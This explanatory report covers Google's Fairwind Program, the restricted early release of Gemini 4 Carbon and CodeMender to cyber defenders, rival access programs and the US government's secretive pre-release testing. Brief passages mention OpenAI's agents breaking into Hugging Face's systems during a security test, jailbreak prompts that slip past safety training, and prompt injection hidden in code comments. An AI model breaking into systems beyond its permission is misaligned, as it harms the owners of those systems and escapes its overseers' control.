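# Google's Fairwind Program and the restricted release of Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders

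## Why AI models that find software flaws may go to defenders first

Gemini 4 Carbon is a large language model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It was the company's strongest model when Google announced it on 28 October 2026. Google offered it first to selected defenders, people and organizations that protect computer systems, such as a national cyber agency, a hospital's security team or a software maintainer. General release to developers, businesses and consumers followed 13 days later, on 10 November. Defenders got access through Google's Fairwind Program, which Flynn (2026) had introduced on 2 September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* as "a limited access program for governments and trusted partners".

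Google names the fourth-generation models in its Gemini family after chemical elements. Argon came first. Carbon followed two weeks later, according to *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026), and Google DeepMind now also lists Hydrogen and Neon. Fairwind is solely Google's program, but Google says it also takes part in the US government's separate, voluntary arrangement for testing new models before their release.

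Google's rivals Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back in this way earlier in 2026, for much the same reason. Their models had become very good at finding flaws in software, and an attacker can use such a flaw as readily as a defender can fix it.

### How a flaw gets fixed

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make software do something its owner does not allow. An exploit is a method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Defenders also write exploits, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

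*Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's progress report of 22 May 2026, describes a vulnerability that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. The model also wrote an exploit that an attacker could have used to put up a fake bank website that looked perfectly genuine to customers.

AI has changed the discovery of flaws more than any other step. Finding them used to take expertise that few people have, and many sat unnoticed for years. The launch statement of the same project, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes two flaws that Mythos Preview found. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, and the other was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. When Anthropic ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects (software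 whose code anyone may read and reuse), the model flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity.

Somebody then has to confirm each suspected flaw by reproducing it, judge how serious it is, check that no fix already exists, and write a report for the maintainers, the people who look after the code. A model can do some of this, but Anthropic still used six outside security firms. By late May the reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. Of these, 1,587 (about nine in ten) were real, and 1,094 of those deserved a high or critical rating, so the model had overestimated the severity of nearly a third of the real flaws.

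Patching is even slower, and maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, and it knew of patches for 75. Part of the gap exists because finders customarily give maintainers 90 days before publishing the details, and most of that time remained. Anthropic also thinks it missed some fixes that maintainers didn't announce. But several maintainers told the company that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

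Models can also write patches, which saves a lot of work when the code's owner has staff to check them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses that ran Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary public model, over their own code patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Open-source projects depend much more on volunteers, and they have far fewer accepted patches than findings. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the home page of its program for defenders, lists 1,885 findings across 65 open-source projects, 661 patches, and 458 patches that maintainers have accepted. Some of the findings may turn out to be false alarms, so these figures don't give a success rate.

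Models help least with installing patches. The wolfSSL flaw now has a patch, but a device stays exposed until its manufacturer adopts the new version and its owner installs the update. Anthropic acknowledges that its advice on this is not new. It recommends installing patches faster, making updates easy, and keeping up basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which work whether or not a particular patch has arrived.

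An attacker needs only a flaw and a working exploit, both of which a model can speed up, while a defender has to get through the whole sequence. In July, Popa and Flynn (2026), of Google's own security staff, wrote in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* of AI agents finding vulnerabilities "faster than defenders can fix them". The Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP concluded in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that organizations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Giving defenders the model early lets them begin the slow work before attackers have the same tool, though it is unclear how much of it they can do in two weeks.

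### One request, two kinds of user

It is difficult to release the model to everybody and train it to refuse only attackers, because finding flaws is a dual-use skill that serves both attackers and defenders. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A hospital's programmers might type it before an update, and a thief who has copied the hospital's code might type the same words. The model could not determine from the request or the code which of them was asking.

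Developers rely on training, filters and monitoring, together called guardrails, to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A guardrail that blocks a request from an attacker also blocks the same request from a defender, so companies restrict use by type of task. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page from October 2026, anyone can use the company's public models to review code, patch known problems or look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. Its filters may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation. Exploit validation is part of confirming a flaw, so the guardrail can hinder defenders at a stage where they are already short of staff.

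OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how GPT-5.5's response to one prompt changed with the user's level of access. The prompt asked for a working demonstration of a publicly known vulnerability, which a defender might use to check that a patch holds. The standard version refused or offered safer substitutes, such as a tool that checks which version of the software is running. The same model, set up for verified defenders, wrote the demonstration.

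OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how several versions of the company's models handled a set of advanced security requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them. It completed 2.0% with the outer filters switched off, so nearly all the refusals came from the model's training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security specialists, completed 95.0%. These requests were among the riskiest a defender could make, so the rates reveal little about everyday work. However, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

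### What each kind of release costs

General release reaches the most defenders, including small ones that no company would think to invite. It also reaches attackers, and guardrails only partly stop them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to get around its safety training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring add further protection, but about one in twelve of these prompts got past the model itself. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a model like Mythos Preview.

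Under a restricted release, the developer gives the model only to vetted users it has chosen, either for a time or permanently. This mainly disadvantages everyone it does not choose. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, when it was admitting about 200 organizations. This scarcity gives the developer a good deal of power. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But OpenAI also vets applicants, and gives its most permissive models to relatively few of them.

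Releasing a model to defenders first also has more mundane drawbacks. Paying customers dislike waiting. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* recounts that users complained when OpenAI released Astra in stages, and that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized. The chosen users also often get a version with weaker guardrails, so one dishonest employee or stolen password in the group can do more damage than it could with the public model. This is why so many of the access programs' rules cover logins and monitoring.

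A developer can also release nothing. OpenAI came close to this in August, when it slowed work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Keeping a model inside the company denies it to attackers, but also to defenders, so the vulnerabilities it could have found remain. The protection is also temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. An unreleased model can also do harm. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a security test.

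OpenAI ended the Astra delay on 1 September. It planned to release the model widely with strict guardrails, but limited its advanced security abilities to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI would not name the organizations.

### The programs before Google's

OpenAI opened its access program, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026. Its model at the time, GPT-5.3-Codex, had guardrails for all users. Security professionals who verified their identity could have some of these relaxed, and a smaller group could request an invitation to use more permissive models. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work. On 14 April it expanded the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and gave the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant with fewer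 restrictions. Two days later it named some of the participating organizations, including US Bank and the security company Zscaler, and announced that the American and British government institutes that test AI models also had the variant.

By August, OpenAI's program was called Daybreak and had two levels. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most approved defenders, gives them the general model without its outer filters. Daybreak Red adds the specialist models for people whose authorized work includes testing exploits. Both levels require identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and a signed legal statement, and since 1 September individual members have had to log in with a hardware security key. OpenAI has since promised $1 billion in subsidized access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers, which partly answers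 the complaint that these programs favor large companies.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026 and was much stricter. Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The eleven launch partners were the cloud companies Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic covered up to $100 million of the usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads)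 and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

On 2 June the company added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before joining. The company was looking for software whose failure would be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

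Glasswing had no closing date. In October Anthropic began moving its members into the top tier of a broader scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which has lower tiers for ordinary security teams and individuals, with individuals at the lowest. Anthropic reviews each new applicant for the top tier together with the US government. Anthropic can reject an organization if it cannot verify the organization's identity, or if the law where the organization operates might force the organization to hand over its access. It is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Google, a Glasswing partner from the first day, had been running its own program for a month when Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members.

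## June to September 2026: the US government's voluntary testing of new models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told federal agencies to set up voluntary testing of new models before companies released them to anyone else. He had dropped plans to sign an earlier version in May because he worried it would make American companies lose their lead over China. The final order gives the government up to 30 days with each model. The earlier version allowed up to 90, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

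### What the order provides

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to "covered frontier models" but does not publicly define them. Whether a model is covered depends on a classified benchmark that tests its advanced cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA) had 60 days to develop the benchmark. The director of the NSA, which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, makes the final decision on which models are covered. The director must first consult the National Cyber Director at the White House, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

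A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development falls under the order. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. The order counts these days back from the day when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", although press reports usually count them back from public release. The government can therefore get the model first, followed by trusted partners and then everyone else. If Carbon was a covered model and Google's selected defenders were trusted partners in this sense, the government's 30 days would have ended by 28 October, when the defenders got the model, and not on 10 November.

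Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order also directs CISA to help state and local authorities and the operators of "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order doesn't mention Google's Fairwind Program, and Google could run the program without it. Some reports treat Fairwind as part of the order, probably because the order also provides for some defenders to get new models early. Google adds to the confusion by describing Fairwind as a program for "trusted partners", the same term the order uses.

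The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them and distribute patches. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It is aimed at the slow steps after discovery. Its legal footing was uncertain because the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information through it was due to expire on 30 September. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a senior official acknowledged that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law was not renewed.

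The order does not give the government power to approve or block a release, even if officials dislike a test result. Its section on testing rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part.

### How voluntary it was in practice

The government did have other laws it could use. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that forced it to suspend worldwide access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 came back first, for an undisclosed group of trusted partners, and the bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June. This account comes from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is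 suing the government over the testing arrangement, but the press also reported the main events at the time.

Later in June, two White House offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before a wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. It released the model more widely on 9 July.

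In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the lists of partners in their access programs. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* pairs this report with a White House official's reply that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. Both statements can be true, since approving a list of partners differs from approving a release. In practice the difference may be small, because a company that had just seen the government take Anthropic's models off the market would have good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

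Government records that came to light in the autumn lend some support to the CNBC report. They include 28 messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government drew the names from confidential customer lists it had received. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarizes the government's index of the records, dates them from 25 June to 17 September. Officials were therefore clearing partners five weeks before they finished the rules for doing so. The index does not name the companies, so it is unclear whether Google was among them.

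### The framework of August

Those rules are a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, one day before the order's deadline. The White House announced on 3 August that it was complete, so some accounts give that as the completion date. According to Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, officials described the tests as cybersecurity assessments of whether advanced models can carry out attacks. They did not publish the document, and a month later CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that it was still unpublished.

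Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended White House briefings on 4 August and spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix problems.

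The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This is a large gap for a process concerned with hacking, because a developer cannot withdraw an open model or monitor its users once people have copied it. But a limited head start for defenders would make less sense for an open model, because the developer loses control of access when the model is released.

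The Commerce Department had a center for testing models before the order. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration later renamed it CAISI. It evaluates models for risks involving biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI signed testing agreements with the department in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the new framework would probably resemble these evaluations. But the order gives the center's parent agency only a consultative role and puts the NSA in charge of deciding which models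 qualify. How the two sets of testers divide the work is not public.

The White House has not published a list of participating companies either. According to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the 4 August meeting. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that Google attended too. Attending did not commit the companies to anything, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements afterwards.

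Google's part is better documented than most. It signed the May agreement and, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, commented on a draft of the framework, helping to shape rules that would apply to its own models. On 21 July it said it had given the government its specialist security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release. Google was thus already working with the testers before the framework existed. It later said that Carbon had gone through the government's process too.

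### The dispute over secrecy

The administration has only partly explained its case for confidentiality. The order requires the benchmark to be classified but gives no reason. One plausible reason is that foreign governments could learn from a published threshold what American agencies can measure, and developers could learn how to stay just below it. Companies also have an interest in secrecy, since they are handing over unreleased products, and the order promises them confidentiality and protection of their intellectual property. The order neither classifies the framework itself nor requires its publication. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

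Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. It also points out that this administration has punished AI companies before for limiting the use of their technology, so secret criteria could hide favoritism. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on 9 September that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the document.

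The lawsuit has produced very little. In mid-September the government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that redactions covered nearly everything except the names of two officials involved. The two sides reached an agreement that month. But on 30 October the government withheld all 30 key records, including the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* and Bot Mutiny. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and also cited commercial secrets and private government deliberations. The national security argument is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified.

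There is a good argument for keeping the test questions secret, and perhaps the names of the partners, whom attackers might target. The argument for keeping the rules of participation secret is much weaker, because a company can hardly volunteer for a process whose terms it doesn't know. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that people in the industry expected some firms to stay out for this reason. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that even the companies in the room had to rely on memory, because officials did not let them scan or photograph the final document. One of its sources described the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies that they would know one when they were making it.

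Critics disagree about whether the arrangement is too strong or too weak. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules", in a post that Forlini quotes. The events of June support Thierer's description, because the government showed it could take a model off the market without a licensing law. McGuire's worry applies when a company refuses to cooperate and officials are unwilling to take its model off the market. Under the order, officials can only request cooperation, and they would need another law to compel it.

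The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report harm that a model causes before its release, according to the September Axios report. Such harm had already occurred that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Congress has passed no equivalent, and existing state laws do not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

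The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy research organization, published constructive criticism of the testing on 9 October in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The paper objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It also objects that the government has published no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Treasury and Homeland Security help design the benchmark, but they too belong to the executive branch.

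The federation proposes having federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the tests. These centers already have secure facilities and government contracts, and they don't depend on money from the developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Commerce Department's testing center, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Adding an assessor would take time, which is a drawback when the review lasts at most 30 days. But the proposal addresses much of the administration's case, because outsiders could check the benchmark without anyone publishing it.

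Concerns about independence grew in the autumn. On 8 November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the Commerce Department's testing center, by then called CAISSI, had begun reporting informally to a White House office. When Google put Carbon on general release two days later, the public still had no official text to use in judging Google's statement that the model had been through the government's process.

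## July to September 2026: Google builds the Fairwind Program

Google announced a restricted security model of its own on 21 July 2026, while officials in Washington were still working on the testing framework. It planned to offer the model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, only to governments and trusted partners through a pilot program. They would use it inside CodeMender, Google's software agent for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. On 2 September, Google replaced the model with a stronger one, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and launched the Fairwind Program to distribute it. Google, not the US government, runs Fairwind. The company chooses the partners, sets the rules and supplies the models, and government agencies take part as users.

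Google started with a cheap model, whereas Anthropic had built its program around an expensive one. Flash is the fast, low-cost line of the Gemini family, and Google trained 3.5 Flash further on security work to make the Cyber version. Popa and Flynn justify the choice by noting that a large program can run in an enormous number of ways, depending on its input, and a flaw may show up in only a few of them. If each call to a model is expensive, a defender can afford to examine only a small part of the code. CodeMender instead calls the small model many times, has it follow different paths through the code, and combines the results into one report.

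A cheap model also suits work that defenders have to repeat. *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, an AI model for cybersecurity* (2026), a summary by Thailand's national cyber response team, ThaiCERT, lists frequent scans, reviews before a release, and checks of each code change.

### How CodeMender works

CodeMender predates the pilot. Mitchell's (2025) *Google Cloud Security launches CodeMender for bug fixes* reported that it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, some with up to 4.5 million lines of code. People reviewed the fixes before they were sent out. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, it also proactively rewrote old code to remove whole classes of vulnerability.

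On the day it announced the pilot, Google also opened a preview of CodeMender to its ordinary cloud customers, who could run it with public Gemini models. Google restricted only the Cyber model. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) wrote in *Now in preview* that Google would reserve it for "a small set of governments and trusted partners" and expand access over time.

CodeMender is a harness, a collection of prompts, tools and control software that turns a general language model into an agent for one kind of work. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* describes an agent that runs on Google's servers and decides what to do next, and a smaller program on the customer's machine that carries out the agent's commands and sends back the results.

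The model first searches the customer's code for common kinds of flaws, such as memory corruption, weak cryptography, and injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a command. The customer can explain how the application works and which threats matter most. A customer who has a list of suspected flaws from another scanner can import it and skip the search.

CodeMender then tries to confirm each suspected flaw by attacking it. It builds the software, writes an exploit and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the customer controls. If the attack works, the customer knows to fix the flaw early. A failed attack is less conclusive, because the flaw may be real but too hard for the model to exploit. These tests automate part of the work that Anthropic had used six outside security firms to do.

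CodeMender writes patches for confirmed flaws and shows them in the programmers' usual tools as comparisons of the old and new code. Customers can describe their coding conventions so that the patches match the surrounding code.

In the last step, CodeMender tests the patch, and a language model judges whether it would break anything that worked before. A programmer must then read and approve the patch before it enters the code. This approval is an important safeguard, since the model that judges a patch may miss the same problems as the model that wrote it. A team without spare programmers will therefore still have a backlog, though each item should take less time. CodeMender's work ends with the approved patch, before anyone installs the update.

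*From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) acknowledges that many AI-written patches take volunteer maintainers more time to review than they save. On 29 July Google therefore connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, a free service it has run since 2016. OSS-Fuzz feeds a program large amounts of unusual input until it crashes, a technique called fuzzing. A crash shows a real bug, so the service produces almost no false alarms. It now passes the details of each crash to CodeMender, which looks for the underlying cause and writes a patch.

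Google tests each of these patches in isolation. The patched program must compile, no longer crash on the same input, and still pass its functional tests. Google's engineers also review every patch during the trial phase, and the company sends nothing to projects that forbid AI-written code. The service covers only memory-safety flaws in programs written in C and C++. But projects already enrolled in OSS-Fuzz get the patches without applying, which makes this route much easier for volunteers than a vetted program.

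### The V8 test and its limits

Google tested Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. V8 is a natural target for attackers because it runs code from every site a person visits. Google gave three models the same number of calls and counted the vulnerabilities it could confirm. It counted each one only once because weaker models tend to report the same flaw repeatedly. Popa and Flynn report 55 for 3.5 Flash Cyber, 47 for the ordinary 3.5 Flash and 36 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Cyber model found 10 that neither of the others did.

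The specialist model thus found about 50% more vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. The underlying model, 3.5 Flash, found 11 more than Opus 4.6, and Google's special security training added another eight. This matters for the case for restricted release, because 3.5 Flash was already public and found 85% as many vulnerabilities as the model Google was withholding. But a member of the public would have to get past 3.5 Flash's guardrails, which the count does not reflect. The 10 flaws that only the specialist found may have been the hardest ones, although Google did not break the results down by severity.

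The test gave each model the same number of calls, but a defender with a fixed budget could call a cheaper model more often. Google found that 3.5 Flash Cyber kept finding new flaws as the number of calls rose, so the test probably understates the small model's value. However, Google ran the test on its own software and did not say how many calls each model got. The test also covered only one codebase, and the difference of eight might be smaller or larger on another.

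Opus 4.6 was also no longer Anthropic's best model. Google ran a related test using the system that scans each change to Chrome's code, and said the test included no competitors' models released after Opus 4.6 because their guardrails made them refuse the tasks. The same refusals may well explain why Google used Opus 4.6 on V8. If so, the V8 test compared Google's specialist model with the strongest rival that would perform the task, and the strongest rival overall might have done better.

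Unlike most public benchmarks, the Chrome scanning test used vulnerabilities that had never been published, so no model could have seen the answers in training. Google's Big Sleep team, which hunts for vulnerabilities with AI, built another evaluation from critical, well-hidden flaws in complex software such as Chrome and Safari. In that evaluation, 3.5 Flash Cyber clearly beat the ordinary 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash.

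Google also used CyberGym, a public benchmark of hundreds of real vulnerabilities. Google let CodeMender call the model up to five times for each final answer, and took competitors' scores from their own announcements. Under these conditions, CodeMender was competitive with much larger models. This fairly tests what a customer would get from the whole product, but it is weak evidence of how the models compare when each gets the same number of calls.

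Google's cloud security researchers had meanwhile tried the model on the company's own systems. Within two hours it had found flaws in public services that would let an outsider run code on Google's machines, and a memory-corruption flaw in a sensitive internal service. It then wrote an exploit that worked every time and got past two standard protections, one that shuffles the layout of a program's memory and one that prevents a program from running data as code.

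### The model that launched Fairwind

By September Google had released three Flash models in six weeks. The third, Gemini 3.8 Flash, came in two versions built on the same foundation. Google made the ordinary version generally available. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, only trusted defenders can have the Cyber version because it has looser restrictions on security work.

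Flynn, a Google vice president for security and privacy, presented Fairwind as an alternative to two flawed options. Defenders could pay for enormous models that were hard to control across a company's code, or use small open models that struggled with complicated repairs and build the surrounding tools themselves. Fairwind offered a small specialist model with the tools included.

On CyberGym, the new model scored 86.2%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026). The 2.4-point lead is small enough for differences in setup to matter. If Google again allowed five calls per answer, as it had in July, CodeMender may account for some of the lead. CyberGym covers only C and C++, so Google built an internal benchmark covering 20 programming languages.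 The model found the vulnerability in more than 70% of those cases.

CWE-Bench measures patching, so it is more relevant to the slow part of a defender's work. Its result is also the only one here from an outside company, Collinear. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber solved 47.2% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 47.8% for a leading model that Google did not name. Google says its model cost much less to run, and that no competitor in the comparison was both cheaper and better.

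But both models failed more than half the time. In the launch post, Flynn promised "verified, deployment-ready patches in minutes", which can describe only the patches that pass CodeMender's checks. A cheap model can make several attempts and discard the failures if the checks reliably identify them. A customer's success rate therefore depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model.

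Google's own teams reported large gains:

- Chrome's security team got 2.6 times as many correct patches from 3.8 Flash Cyber as from the best commercial models, which were much larger.
- Wiz, Google's cloud security company, found that the model caught 7.5% to 9.7% more of the flaws in an internal test of simulated attacks than other leading models did, at between a half and a fifth of the cost.
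- The cloud researchers found a critical vulnerability in under two hours. They said that such a discovery usually takes months.

These results come from people who defend real systems, so they reflect practice better than a benchmark score does. But Google gave no underlying counts for the Chrome result and did not name the competing models. Its teams also know their own code unusually well, so a hospital or town council might not see the same improvement.

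The savings may be large. *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (Constantin, 2026) gives the price of the ordinary 3.8 Flash as $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, with both prices doubling after the end of the year. Anthropic had priced Mythos Preview at $25 and $125. If the Cyber version costs about as much as the ordinary one, Google's introductory price per token is roughly a thirtieth of Anthropic's. The difference per repaired flaw would be smaller, because CodeMender makes many calls and Google acknowledges that 3.8 Flash sometimes uses more tokens than its predecessor.

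### Why Google put patching first

Google says it invested in fixing vulnerabilities from the start and prioritized this over offensive skills such as exploitation, to give defenders an advantage over attackers. The reasoning is sound but limited. Unlike an exploit, which helps anyone who wants to break in, a patch mostly helps someone who has the right to change the software. An attacker who got access to the model through a stolen account would therefore have relatively little use for its patching skill.

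The separation is incomplete because finding flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders, and Google trained the model to be very good at it. CodeMender also needs exploits to confirm the flaws it finds. The July model had already written a completely reliable exploit, and nothing suggests that its successor lost this ability. Even a patch can help attackers, because it reveals a flaw that remains on systems where the patch hasn't been installed. Google's priorities make the model more useful to defenders, but they don't make it safe to give to everyone, and Google did not treat it as safe.

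An agent that reads other people's code is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a comment or file for the model to follow. Google reports that the Gemini 3.8 models became much better at resisting these attacks, as measured by the security company Gray Swan. This resistance protects the defender rather than the public, and it is particularly useful when CodeMender scans open-source software written by strangers.

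### Applying to the program

At Fairwind's launch, Google gave priority to governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure (such as health care, telecommunications, energy and finance), and companies whose software many others depend on. The last group is small but important, because one repair in a widely used product can protect millions of people outside the program.

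An organization applies through its account team at Google Cloud, the company's business computing service. The program's home page, Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, directs anyone who is not yet a Cloud customer to instructions for getting started with the service. Google reviews applications and replies to applicants that meet its criteria, but does not promise a date. This process is more convenient for a bank that already rents Google's servers than for a small water company that uses a competitor or a volunteer who maintains an encryption library at home. It also gives Google a commercial reason to run the program, since defenders who want its best security model have to deal with its sales organization.

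Google runs a background check on each applicant, covering its security history and record of ethical conduct. The ethical check should exclude front companies and businesses that have sold hacking services to abusive customers. Security history matters even for an honest applicant, because an organization that intruders regularly break into could lose control of its access. Google has not explained how serious a past breach must be to count against an applicant. This is a problem for hospitals and local governments, which criminals attack often and which probably need the help most.

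Accepted partners may use the models only for defense and academic research. Google permits some dual-use tasks, including authorized threat simulation, in which defenders attack a system with its owner's consent to test its defenses. Partners may also reverse engineer software, which means working out how a program functions without its source code, and take apart malware to learn what it does. The model cannot reliably check that an owner has consented to a simulated attack, so the consent requirement relies mainly on the partner's honesty and records.

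Within each organization, only the internal cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams may use the models. Incident responders deal with attacks under way, and penetration testers try to break into their own employer's systems. A bank with 50,000 employees might therefore have only a few dozen users. Having fewer users reduces the chance that one is dishonest and leaves fewer accounts for an outsider to steal.

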